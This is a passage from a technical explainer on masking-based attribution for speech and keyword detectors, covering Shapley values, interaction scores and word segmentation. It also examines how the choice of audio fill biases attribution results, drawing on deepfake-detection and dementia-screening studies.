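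Silencing a common consonant caused fewer errors than silencing a rare one that distinguishes as many pairs of words, as "c" and "b" distinguish "cat" and "bat". With the number of pairs held constant, the rank correlation between a consonant's frequency and its error rate, averaged over three recognisers, ranged from −0.42 in Czech to −0.78 in English. Among equally common consonants, silencing those that distinguish more pairs caused more errors, although the result for Czech wasn't statistically significant. The consonant rankings only partly matched across languages. Yeo and colleagues treat their scores as upper limits, because a mispronounced consonant usually keeps some of its sound and a silenced one keeps none. They haven't yet compared the rankings with results from human listeners.

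Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, silenced spoken numbers, which are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence. For example, they zeroed the audio for "50" in "we also had 50 international US experts" and checked whether the recogniser still wrote it. They tested 11 open-source recognisers. On LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, the recognisers with the highest rates still wrote about 40% of the silenced numbers.

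To see how much of this came from guessing, Lebryk and colleagues compared the log-probability of the number given the masked recording with its log-probability given silence, supplying the surrounding transcript in both cases. For four recognisers, the remaining audio made the right number more likely when the voice was a test-collection speaker's, real or cloned. The advantage almost vanished when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentence. These models had apparently learned to use features of familiar test recordings to recover masked words.

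Leave-one-out gives a score near zero to a word that the model can restore in this way. The score correctly shows that the output barely changes without the word, but the model may still have used the word's sound when it was there.

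## Words that duplicate or depend on one another

A word can also score near zero because another word supplies the same evidence, as with "surfers" and "beach" earlier. When a detector needs two parts together, as with "foot" and "ball", masked-out makes the opposite error by giving each part full credit for the whole effect.

### Two detectors that single-word masking misreads

A hypothetical detector for the keyword "beach" gives a high score if the audio contains either "surfers" or "beach", while another for the command "lights off" requires both words.

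| Words left audible | Score for "beach" | Score for "lights off" |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Only one of them | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Silencing either word lowers the first detector's score by only 0.01, but silencing both lowers it by 0.90. Keeping either word alone raises the score by 0.89, from 0.05 to 0.94.

With "lights off", silencing either word lowers the score by 0.90, but keeping only one of them does not raise it. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives a natural example from text, the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" expresses no opinion by itself, so keeping only that word should have almost no effect, yet "not" reverses the meaning of "heartwarming".

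Using gradients instead of masking doesn't solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero.

One extra run, on silence, can reveal words that duplicate or depend on one another. If words simply add to the score, the drops from masking each one should sum to the difference between the scores for the full recording and for silence. That difference is 0.90 for both detectors, but the drops total 0.02 for "beach" and 1.80 for "lights off". In "Turn up the bedroom heat", the drops for the location total 1.415. A probability can't drop by more than 1, so those words can't simply be adding. The check can miss a problem when a recording contains both duplicate and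 dependent words, because a total that is too low for one pair can offset a total that is too high for another.

### Sharing out the score with Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. For a recording, we start from silence, restore the segments one at a time and credit each with the rise it causes in the detection score. We then average each segment's credit over all possible orders.

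For the "beach" detector, restoring "surfers" first gives that word 0.89 and "beach" 0.01. Restoring "beach" first swaps the two values, so each word averages (0.89 + 0.01)/2 = 0.45. For "lights off", the word restored first gets 0 and the other gets 0.90, so each word also averages 0.45.

With d segments, and v(S) for the score when only the segments in the set S are audible, the Shapley value of segment i is:

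φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other segments, and |S| is the number of segments in S. Sarpong and Commey explain the fraction as the chance that exactly the members of S come before i when the segments are put in random order.

Both forms of masking appear in this sum. The difference in the second bracket is the masked-in gain when S is empty and the masked-out fall when S contains all the other segments. Covert and colleagues point out that each form puts all its weight on one such difference, whereas the Shapley value averages them all. The gain and the fall each get a weight of 1/d, so with two words the Shapley value is the average of the two forms. With seven words, the gain and the fall together get only two-sevenths of the weight, and the rest goes to combinations that neither form tries.

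Morais and colleagues approximate this average by silencing windows one by one until nothing is left, then restoring them. In each sweep, the first removal is a masked-out measurement and the last is a masked-in one.

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions:

- The values add up to the difference between the full recording and silence.
- Two segments that always have the same effect get the same value.
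- A segment that never has any effect gets zero.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, its values are the sums of theirs.

The first two conditions are enough to explain why the Shapley values are the same for our detectors. Two interchangeable words must each get half of the 0.90, whatever the detector scores with only one of them present. Each word would also get 0.45 from a detector that scored 0.50 with either word alone, where the two words' effects add. LIME gives the same 0.45 if it weights all four combinations equally.

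Simpler published examples show that inputs that duplicate each other and inputs that depend on each other can get the same Shapley values. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two exact duplicates, either of which earns the full value of 1 on its own, and proves that each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. Sarpong and Commey multiply two inputs, so neither has any value without the other, and each also gets 1/2.

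Shapley values add up to the correct total, and they don't show two decisive words as having no effect. But they don't predict how far the score will fall if one word is removed. The Shapley value here is 0.45, and no single change moves either detector's score by that amount. Masking one word gives the actual fall, which is 0.01 for one detector and 0.90 for the other.

*MinShap* (2026) replaces the average with the smallest contribution a feature makes in any combination, to identify features a model could do without. Here, the smallest contribution is 0.01 for each word in the "beach" recording and 0 for each word in "lights off", so it doesn't separate the two cases either.

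### Masking words in pairs

An interaction score does separate them. It compares what two words do together with what they do separately:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The interaction score is 0.95 − 0.94 − 0.94 + 0.05 = −0.88 for "beach" and 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.90 for "lights off". A negative score suggests that the words duplicate each other, and a positive score suggests that they depend on each other. When a recording has only two segments, the interaction score equals the masked-out fall minus the masked-in gain, so anyone who has run both forms of masking can calculate it without further runs.

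In a longer recording, the interaction between two words depends on which other words are audible. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) sets out the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction over every set of other segments and so requires running all 2^d combinations of d segments. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses only two backgrounds, one with everything else present and one with everything else masked. Many pairs share the same runs, so measuring every pair takes only d² + d + 2 runs when d is at least 5.

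| Segments | One at a time | All pairs, two backgrounds | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 58 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 112 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 422 | 1,048,576 |

Tsang and colleagues square each interaction because they want only its strength. We have to keep the sign to distinguish duplicates from words that work together.

The interaction between two words should also be measured separately with the other words silent and with them audible. Suppose a detector needs all three words of "kitchen lights off". The interaction between "lights" and "off" is 0 when "kitchen" is silent and 0.90 when it is audible. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0.45 and gives the other two pairs the same score, so the scores don't show that the detector needs all three words.

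Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that this can get worse. In their example, the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on. Some indices give every pair a score of zero, while others give scores of 1/4 or −1/4 that wrongly suggest two-way effects. They propose reporting three numbers for each feature instead of one per pair:

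- The unique part is the feature's smallest contribution in any background.
- The redundant part is its contribution alone minus that smallest one.
- The synergistic part is its largest contribution minus its contribution alone.

Aghilar and colleagues divide a word's contribution into what it adds alone, what it duplicates from other words, and what it adds only in combination with them. They define these parts by the reduction in a model's error, but the same arithmetic works on detection scores. For each word in the "beach" recording, the three values are 0.01, 0.88 and 0. For each word in "lights off", they are 0, 0 and 0.90. Calculating exact values requires scoring the recording with every combination of words masked.

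The interaction of −0.88 between "surfers" and "beach" means that the two words overlap, not that they are evidence against the keyword. Tsang and colleagues make the same point with "bad" and "awful" in a negative review, where the interaction score can be positive although both words lower the prediction. They therefore report the joint effect separately, as the output with only those words present minus the output with everything masked. For "surfers" and "beach", that effect is 0.90.

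Words that conflict can also produce a negative interaction score. If "beach" alone scores 0.90, "ski" alone scores 0.05 and the two together score 0.45, the interaction is −0.45 even though "ski" duplicates nothing. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore counts two features as redundant only if either one alone is nearly enough and the two together neither greatly exceed the stronger one nor contradict it.

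Saturation affects interaction scores too. If silence gives a z of −3, "sandy" adds 3 and "beach" adds 5, the interaction is −0.34 in probabilities but exactly 0 in log-odds, because the words' effects simply add. The "beach" detector in the table still has an interaction of −5.5 in log-odds, so saturation alone does not explain it.

Rounding affects interaction scores less than it affects small masked-out falls. If a service rounds scores to two decimals, each can be off by up to 0.005, so a measured fall of 0.01 could be anything from 0 to 0.02. The interaction of −0.88 combines four scores and can be off by at most 0.02. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied text models that choose among options supplied by the user, including one behind a service that rounds this way. Interaction scores still detected redundant evidence there, but no method Brom tested gave reliable error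 ranges for the effect of a single word.

A rough test is possible even when a service returns only "yes" or "no". *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives a model two inputs together, then each one alone, and checks which single inputs reproduce the joint answer. Either input was enough if both do, and the model needed both if neither does. At a threshold of 0.5, this rule classifies both of our detectors correctly with two extra runs each. In a longer recording, both words could also fail to reproduce the answer because the evidence is in a third word.

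Only the strongest interactions are likely to persist when the formula changes. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several indices on a sentence containing "completely blown away". Three Shapley-based indices all ranked "blown" and "away" as the strongest pair, with scores from 0.29 to 0.35. The next strongest pair was different for each index, with "remember" and "blown" for one, "the" and "first" for another, and "was" and "remember" for the third.

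Groups of more than two words soon become too numerous to test exhaustively. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites about 20,000 model runs for an earlier method to find interactions among up to five of 100 features. The paper's own method needs about a tenth as many. It masks random combinations of features, fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The reduction in runs depends on a pattern the paper reports in language models, where an important group of features usually contains smaller important groups. The tests covered text and images, so whether speech detectors follow the same pattern is an open question.

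### SGPA: computing Shapley values over words

Sounds interact, as words do, and this affects where a recording should be cut. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between consecutive slices of audio in wav2vec 2.0, replacing masked slices with silence. The slices interacted more around a boundary between a consonant and a vowel than around one between two consonants. Cutting a recording into very short slices therefore separates evidence that the model uses jointly, and also greatly increases the computation needed for Shapley values.

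*SGPA* (Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha, 2026) addresses both problems by using whole words as the segments. The audio-language model it studies divides sound into tokens, about 50 for a short prompt. Exact Shapley values for 50 tokens need about 10^15 runs, which would take more than 35,000 years at a millisecond per run (the paper gives about 35 years, apparently an arithmetic slip).

SGPA stands for Spectrogram-Guided Phonetic Alignment, and it has four steps:

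1. Split the transcript into words and letters, and record which word each letter belongs to.
2. Align the letters with the audio using a CTC recogniser, which gives rough start and end times.
3. Search a short stretch around each boundary and move the boundary to the quietest, most stable point.
4. Merge the letters back into words, each of which becomes one segment that the program can silence.

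The third step places the boundary where 0.8E + 0.2F is lowest, where E is the energy of the sound at each moment and F is how much its spectrum changes from one frame to the next. This point is often in a pause between words, where a switch to silence is less abrupt. But the consonants "p", "t" and "k" contain a brief silence, so the boundary could land just before the final "t" of "heat" and assign that sound to the next word. Pozorski and colleagues compared SGPA only with the model's own tokens, not with unadjusted word boundaries, so the benefit of this step is unknown.

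The test of SGPA used 100 one-sentence prompts, which averaged about seven words and two and a half seconds. A speech synthesiser read each prompt in a male and a female voice. For the female voice, SGPA reduced the average number of runs from 2,552 to 59 and the time from about 30 minutes to 66 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The results for the male voice were similar.

The program uses those 59 runs to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of combinations. It compares the output for a group of segments with the output for the remaining segments, and uses the difference to update the estimate for every segment in the group. It then does more runs where the differences vary most. Pozorski and colleagues state a budget of 3n² runs for n segments, which would be 147 for seven words and 7,500 for 50 tokens. The counts they report are much closer to n², and they don't explain the gap.

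Sampling hardly seems necessary for a seven-word prompt. Running all 128 combinations would take about two and a half minutes at the same speed and would give exact Shapley values and every interaction score. Ten words would take about 19 minutes, so sampling becomes more useful as sentences get longer.

The choice of segments also changes the attributions. If we cut "lights" in "lights off" into two halves and the detector needs both, there are three necessary segments, and each gets 0.90/3 = 0.30. The value of "off" drops from 0.45 to 0.30, although the detector and the recording haven't changed.

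Pozorski and colleagues compared how concentrated attributions were when segments were words and when they were tokens, and found significant differences in five of six comparisons. With words, the top fifth of segments accounted for a larger share of the total attribution, but normalised entropy, which is higher when attributions are more even, also rose.

Much of the difference between word and token results may be a side effect of the measures. The top fifth of seven words, rounded up, is two words, or 29% of them, while the top fifth of 50 tokens is exactly 20%. The entropy measure divides by the square root of the number of segments, so perfectly even attributions score about 0.74 for seven segments and 0.55 for 50. The comparison shows that word and token results aren't interchangeable, but not which better reflect the model. With both, the earliest part of the prompt received a disproportionate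 share of the attribution.

The evidence so far covers one model and clean, synthetic English speech. Pozorski and colleagues tuned the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on English and haven't tested them on other languages, including tonal ones. SGPA also needs a transcript, and on real recordings, the recogniser's errors would add to the aligner's.

### When the speaker repeats the keyword

The most obvious duplicate is a second occurrence of the keyword. In "this beach is quieter than the other beach", silencing either "beach" leaves the other audible. If the detector uses max pooling, the strongest response sets the score, so silencing the weaker occurrence may not change it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. When every agent had an identical clone, leave-one-out scores collapsed because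 the clone could always do the missing agent's work.

Some pairwise tests also miss duplication when a word occurs three times. Suppose any one occurrence is enough for a score of 0.95. If the rest of the recording is audible, silencing two occurrences still leaves the third, so every pair has an interaction of 0. The test detects the duplication only if the rest of the recording is silent, when each pair has an interaction of 0.95 − 0.95 − 0.95 + 0.05 = −0.90.

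Shapley values credit every occurrence of a repeated word, but they divide the total among them. The same 0.90 gives each occurrence 0.45 if there are two and 0.30 if there are three. In a ranking of segments, a keyword that the speaker repeats often enough could fall below a minor word that occurs once.

An investigator who has a transcript can solve this by silencing all occurrences of the word together, as one segment. The masked-out fall is then 0.90 however many times the speaker says the word. The investigator can mask each occurrence separately afterwards to see whether the detector responds to it.

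Without a transcript, masked-in is easier to use, because a second "beach" outside the window is silenced and can't affect the result. The window search already computes a score for each window but usually returns only the highest. Returning every well-separated window with a high score would find both occurrences without extra computation, although it would also return words such as "surfers" that are enough by themselves to trigger the detection.

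A masked-out search has to work in rounds, silencing the best window permanently and then searching again until the score is close to that of silence. However, if silencing one occurrence barely changes the score, the first round may pick the wrong window. Each round also repeats the whole search, which took 437 runs in the earlier three-second example.

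## What replaces the masked audio

A program that masks half a second of a recording has to fill the gap with something, usually zeros, and the detector responds to this fill as well as to the missing word. The examples so far have treated a fall in the detection score as evidence that the silenced sound mattered, but the fill can also lower the score. If silencing "beach" lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, the cause may be the missing word, or the detector may be behaving erratically because its training data contained no recordings with a gap in them.

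### Missing evidence or unfamiliar input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar input can reduce a model's accuracy. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

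Hooker and colleagues recommend testing an attribution by removing the pixels it ranks highest, training a new model on the altered images and measuring how far accuracy falls. But the result describes the new model rather than the original, as one of their own examples shows. Their artificial data had 16 input numbers, only four of which carried information about the answer. Removing the other 12 quickly ruined the original model's accuracy, while a retrained model lost none until the four began to be removed. They conclude that testing without retraining is misleading, but the original model did depend on the 12. All 16 numbers share a common noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it. Retraining hides this dependence. A speech detector might use the hiss in a pause in the same way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the test has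 a persistent bias related to how blurry an attribution is.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue instead, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, that training never taught the model what to do with the fill, so its response depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. For one trained model, they say, the score clearly fell because the input changed, and asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about another model. Their example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking a word leaves only a mask symbol, which never occurred in training, so every word's importance is its own score minus an arbitrary number. People expect an attribution to show what the model learned from data, but this one partly reflects that arbitrary number.

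Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that the errors also favour particular answers. When they blacked out random squares in photographs, a convolutional classifier's answers shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of the mask. This shift, which they call missingness bias, made LIME nearly useless on that classifier. Explanations computed with eight different fill colours agreed with one another hardly more than random ones did, and blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the classifier's answer no faster than blacking out random regions.

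These arguments matter less if the gap itself is of interest. Calls over a bad connection can drop out for a fraction of a second, and an engineer testing how a detector handles these dropouts should use the same silence the connection produces. For attribution, a simple control is to apply the same fill to a pause about as long as the masked word, though this fails when the pause is itself evidence. If replacing the pause with zeros lowers the score by 0.10, a fall of 0.12 for a word isn't good evidence that the detector used the word.

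### Keeping one segment leaves mostly fill

With a 300 ms window in a three-second recording, masked-out inputs have 10% of their audio replaced and masked-in inputs have 90% replaced, so masked-in inputs are much less like normal speech.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the corresponding difference for images. One test blanks the most important pixels of a photograph step by step, and the other starts from a blank image and restores them. At each step they measured the image's distance from the nearest training image, as represented inside the network. In the restoring test, 80% of the score came from images far from the training data, while in the blanking test 80% came from images close to it. The restoring test also ranked attribution methods more consistently when the fill changed. Picard and colleagues don't find that consistency reassuring,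 because the test mostly rewards whichever method moves the image away from the blank one fastest.

Yet in Olaleye and colleagues' keyword experiments, masked-in located more than twice as many words as masked-out. One possible reason is that a masked-in window leaves a whole word intact, whereas Hooker and colleagues scattered their changes across the entire picture. Another is that the search only compares windows, so silence that lowers all their scores equally doesn't change which window scores highest. The silence does more harm when someone uses the score itself to measure how much one word contributes.

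The shift also does not cancel out when the windows differ in width. In a three-second recording, 93% is silence with a 200 ms window and 80% with a 600 ms window. If more silence lowers the score, wide windows gain another advantage unrelated to the speech inside them.

### When the model rescales the whole recording

Many speech systems rescale each recording before the network processes it, so that its samples have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Silencing one word before this step therefore also changes the rescaled sample values of all the other words.

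Suppose "beach" takes up 10% of a recording and has a typical amplitude (root mean square) of 0.2, and the rest has 0.1. The standard deviation of the whole recording is √(0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.1²), or about 0.114. Silencing "beach" reduces it to 0.095. The system divides by this smaller number, so every remaining word becomes 20% louder.

Masked-in is again the more extreme case. If a fraction f of the recording remains and the rest is zero, the remaining part has an amplitude of 1/√f after rescaling, however loud it was originally. For a tenth of the recording that is 3.16, compared with 1.75 for "beach" in the full recording. A faint breath kept alone therefore reaches the network as loud as a shouted word of the same length.

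A similar problem affects systems that subtract each feature's average over the recording. If log energy is 10 units lower in digital silence than in speech, silencing 90% of the recording lowers the average by 9 units, so subtracting it leaves the kept word's log energy 9 units higher than it would be without masking. Silencing 10% raises the log energy of the remaining words by only 1 unit.

The remedy is to calculate the average and standard deviation once, from the original recording, and use them for every masked version. This doesn't help with networks that also normalise over time inside their layers. A fill about as loud as the original disturbs these networks less than zeros do.

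### Choosing a fill

Picard and colleagues compared 11 ways to fill the masked parts of an image. They looked at how much information each fill removed, judged by how far the network's raw scores shrank, and how far it pushed the image from the training data. Fills that removed more information pushed the image further from the training data. The main options for masked speech involve the same tradeoff.

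| Fill | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the waveform | The whole sound | Clicks at the edges and an unnaturally clean silence |
| Background noise | The whole sound, if the noise comes from elsewhere | A steady noise, with a change of level at each edge |
| Average features | Everything that varies within the segment | A steady hum |
| Deletion | The sound and its duration | A new join between words, and earlier times for everything after it |
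| Attenuation | Some of the loudness | Very little |
| Generated speech | The original sound | New speech, possibly with the same evidence |

Replacing the masked audio with zeros causes a click because the wave is rarely at zero when the mask begins. A jump from 0.3 in one sample to 0 in the next spreads energy across all frequencies. Fading the sound out over a few milliseconds softens the click but leaves a trace of the word's edge. Real pauses also contain room noise and breathing, so a run of exact zeros is rare in natural recordings.

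Zeros produce silence when the program masks samples, but not when it masks features. The system of Olaleye and colleagues masks cepstral coefficients by setting them to zero. Because these are calculated from the logarithm of the energy, a frame with all of them at zero has the same moderate energy at every frequency, like a steady noise. If the system has already subtracted the average from each coefficient, a frame of zeros is an average frame.

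García-Peguinho and colleagues compared zeros, noise and averages as replacements for audio, using 1,100 clips and three classifiers of everyday sounds. They first replaced each clip completely. With zeros, two classifiers ranked "silence" highest, with scores of 0.61 and 0.33, while the third ranked "music" highest, with 0.19. With noise, all three predicted "white noise" or "static". With each frequency's average level, one classifier predicted "mains hum" for 857 of the clips, with an average score of 0.69, and another often predicted "sine wave".

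Results from García-Peguinho and colleagues show that each fill is itself a sound that affects the classifier's scores. The researchers conclude that no fill is neutral, because none produces a score of 0.5 for all 527 classes. That standard seems too strict, because a silent clip doesn't contain a dog, so a low score for "dog" is correct.

They then masked random parts of each clip. If the fill were harmless, restoring more of the clip should move the outputs steadily from those for pure fill towards those for the original. Instead, much of the movement was sideways, which a method tracking one class can't detect. The sideways part was 41% to 77% as long as the whole movement. Some of this may be legitimate, since half a clip of a band may contain the drums but not the singer. But the main sideways direction often stayed much the same regardless of how much of the clip remained, which suggests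 that the fill was also a cause.

The choice of fill can change which segments an attribution ranks highest. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) used LIME to explain a singing detector, filling the masked segments with zeros, two kinds of very low value, the average value or random noise. They divided each of eight music excerpts into ten segments and listed the three most influential. The lists for different fills had little in common. Random sampling is unlikely to explain the differences, because they used 70,000 masked copies per excerpt and ten segments can be masked in only 1,024 ways.

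Mishra and colleagues then compared fills by checking the explanations against the known positions of the singing. For explanations in time, the average value matched best. This test suits someone who wants to locate singing, but it is weaker evidence about what the detector used, because it assumes that a good explanation points to the singing. If the detector relied on a guitar, a fill that revealed this would score poorly.

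Deletion avoids adding any sound, but it shortens the recording and can join two words into a new phrase. Hase and colleagues tested the equivalent in text by removing random words and measuring the remaining accuracy. Deletion lowered one model's accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than blocking attention to the same words. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using a mask symbol.

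Jain and colleagues also recommend ignoring part of the input inside the network. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and labels each with its position, so a program can leave out some patches without moving the rest. When they did this, the predictions stayed sensible even with large parts of the picture missing. The same approach could work for speech transformers if the program removes vectors before the attention layers mix them. Many of these models start with convolutional layers, though, so the vectors next to a removed word would still contain a little of its audio.

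### Changing the volume by one per cent

Attenuation stays closest to the original recording. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this idea strictly to explaining detectors of synthetic speech in *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection*. They reject masking and silencing because hard edits break up the sound wave and create digital artefacts, which can make the "fake" score fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

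Instead, they raise the amplitude of a chosen region by 1%, which is less than 0.1 decibels. They measure how far the detector's raw score moves in either direction and divide that change by the region's area (its duration times its frequency range). Regions chosen with the help of LIME were 327 times as sensitive per unit of area as regions that a language model chose from the audio alone. For other attribution methods, the ratio was 9 to 22.

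Dividing by area favours small regions, and Li and colleagues describe LIME's regions as often too narrow, so the figure of 327 doesn't mean that LIME found 327 times as much evidence. LIME's time ranges fell entirely inside the fake stretch in 81% of cases, but their average overlap with it was only 0.157, compared with 0.269 for the audio alone.

Unlike masking, a 1% change can't show what would happen without the sound. It measures how sensitive the score is to a slight change in volume, much as a gradient does, and good speech models should barely react to volume. A detector could depend entirely on the word "beach" and give the same score when that word is 1% louder. Li and colleagues make a good case against hard cuts in deepfake detection, but they don't report a direct comparison with masking.

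### Detectors that use silence as evidence

Fills are most troublesome when the detector uses unnatural silence as a cue. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) analysed three detectors of synthetic speech with a gradient method and had researchers label the sounds that mattered most. One detector, AASIST, often treated very clean silence and sharp cuts to silence as signs of a fake. Zeroing a word creates both, so masking a genuine recording could raise the score for "fake" whichever word it removed. Masking everything except one word would surround that word with these same signs.

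To avoid this, they blended each non-speech frame inside the network with the average silence from genuine recordings, using 10% of the original frame and 90% of the average. The table shows the percentage of fakes that each detector accepted as genuine at its original threshold. It also shows the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes and rejects genuine recordings at the same rate.

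| Detector | Fakes accepted, before | Fakes accepted, after | Equal error rate, before | Equal error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06% | 99.99% | 4.06% | 5.08% |
| SLS | 3.98% | 47.01% | 3.98% | 4.54% |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.50% | 5.26% | 5.32% |

The jump to 99.99% shows that AASIST responds strongly to silence, but much of that response is to evidence that the fill added. Staněk and colleagues take the jump as confirmation that AASIST relies on silence. Judging by the equal error rate, though, AASIST with a new threshold still separates real from fake almost as well as before. So the new silence mainly pushed every recording's score towards "genuine", and the detector lost little that it needed to tell them apart. The 10% of original silence may also have preserved some evidence.

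They also replaced the loudest speech frames with an average of their neighbours. AASIST's equal error rate rose to 17.81%, while the other two detectors' rates hardly changed. They attribute the rise to AASIST flagging the smoothed frames as an artificial edit. This explanation doesn't fit the direction of the errors very well, since AASIST accepted 22.41% of fakes but rejected only 8.73% of genuine recordings at the original threshold.

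For a detector like AASIST, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with two fills that bias the results in opposite directions, such as zeros and real room noise. A word that ranks highly with both fills is a much safer finding than a word that ranks highly with only one.

Screening for dementia raises the same issue because loss of fluency is a sign of dementia. Silencing a word creates a pause, and a detector that treats long pauses as evidence of impairment may raise its score even if the word supported the diagnosis. Text versions of these systems have related problems. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a transcript-based model that is right about 83% of the time. Its most influential words included discourse markers and transcription artifacts. When they masked the words that supposedly supported a diagnosis of dementia, the effect was weak or the opposite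 of what was expected. The masking test alone can't show whether the attributions were wrong or the masks disturbed the model.

### Filling the gap with likely speech

In text, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, avoid a fixed fill by averaging over likely replacements. A language model proposes words for the gap, and the method weights the score for each by its probability:

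average score = Σ p(replacement | context) × score with that replacement

Suppose the words that could complete "surfers cross the sandy ..." are "beach" with probability 0.7, "shore" with 0.2 and "path" with 0.1, and the detector's scores for them are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The probability-weighted average score is 0.63 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.80. The attribution for "beach" is then 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, compared with 0.30 when silence replaced it in the earlier example. The smaller number measures how much the actual word adds to what the context already suggests.

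Realistic fills can therefore restore the evidence they are supposed to remove, which hides the model's reliance on it. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generator fills in the masked background, it paints more snow, so the snow appears not to affect the classification. Similarly, a speech generator that restores a masked "beach" after "sandy" would hide that word's effect on the detection decision.

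In tests by Hase and colleagues, averaging often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best fill. They treat lower accuracy as a sign that the altered text is less familiar to the model. That seems unfair to averaging, because a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning, and the model may then be right to change its answer.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) works on images, replacing LIME's blank regions with a single fill generated by an image-completion model and letting the user widen each mask. Wider masks would be useful in speech too, because the generator could otherwise reconstruct a masked word from traces of it in the neighbouring words.

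Some speech generators already repair damaged recordings by filling gaps. *Transient Noise Removal via Diffusion-based Speech Inpainting* (2025) trained one on audiobook recordings with gaps of 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, at least 0.3 seconds apart and never at the start or end. This training suits masked-out inputs when the missing word is in the middle of a sentence, although a typical word, at 0.24 seconds, is slightly shorter than the shortest gap. It doesn't suit masked-in inputs because the generator would have to invent almost the entire recording.

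The closest audio equivalent to averaging seems to be an experiment on music. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) silences one, three or five seconds in the middle of ten-second excerpts. An audio-language model receives the sound before and after the gap and writes five different descriptions of what might be missing. A generator then produces one passage from each description. A speech version would need several plausible words in the speaker's own voice for every gap. Generating five for each of the 437 windows in the earlier search would require 2,185 passages for one three-second recording.

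### Training the detector on masked recordings

The most direct solution is to train the model on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words left. Accuracy on masked text improved by up to 22.9 points, the differences between fills almost disappeared, and accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7 points on average. Jain and colleagues also greatly reduced the problem in their convolutional classifier by retraining it with half of each image masked.

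Training on masked text also changed the attributions. In a set of yes/no questions about short passages, removing the words that a random search had picked as most important lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in ordinary models and 32 points in models trained on masked text. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar input had inflated the larger number. Alternatively, the models trained on masked text may have learned to answer with less evidence.

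Training the detector on masked recordings has a drawback. If a recording keeps the label "beach" after a mask has covered the word, the detector learns to predict "beach" without it. Masking the word later will then change the detector's output less.

Olaleye and colleagues trained their keyword detector with SpecAugment, a common technique that warps the features of each training recording and hides blocks of frequencies and time. They used it to improve training in general and didn't test whether it helped with localisation. García-Peguinho and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because two of their classifiers differed only in whether training included SpecAugment. With SpecAugment, the sideways movement when zeros replaced the masked audio varied about half as much within each clip (7.5 instead of 14.6), and was much smaller when little of the clip remained. The results for noise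 and average fills hardly changed, so familiarity with one fill apparently doesn't carry over to others.

SpecAugment may therefore have made masked-in more reliable for Olaleye and colleagues. It may also have weakened masked-out, by training the detector to keep its score when a block of time is missing. Training the same detector with and without SpecAugment would test for both effects.

A model can also learn a special symbol for missing input. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a text model that learns by reconstructing hidden words. The share of hidden words ranges from none to all during training, so the training data include inputs as sparse as masked-in ones. A speech detector could learn the same way, but its designers would have to plan for this in advance, so the method doesn't help someone investigating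 an existing detector.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

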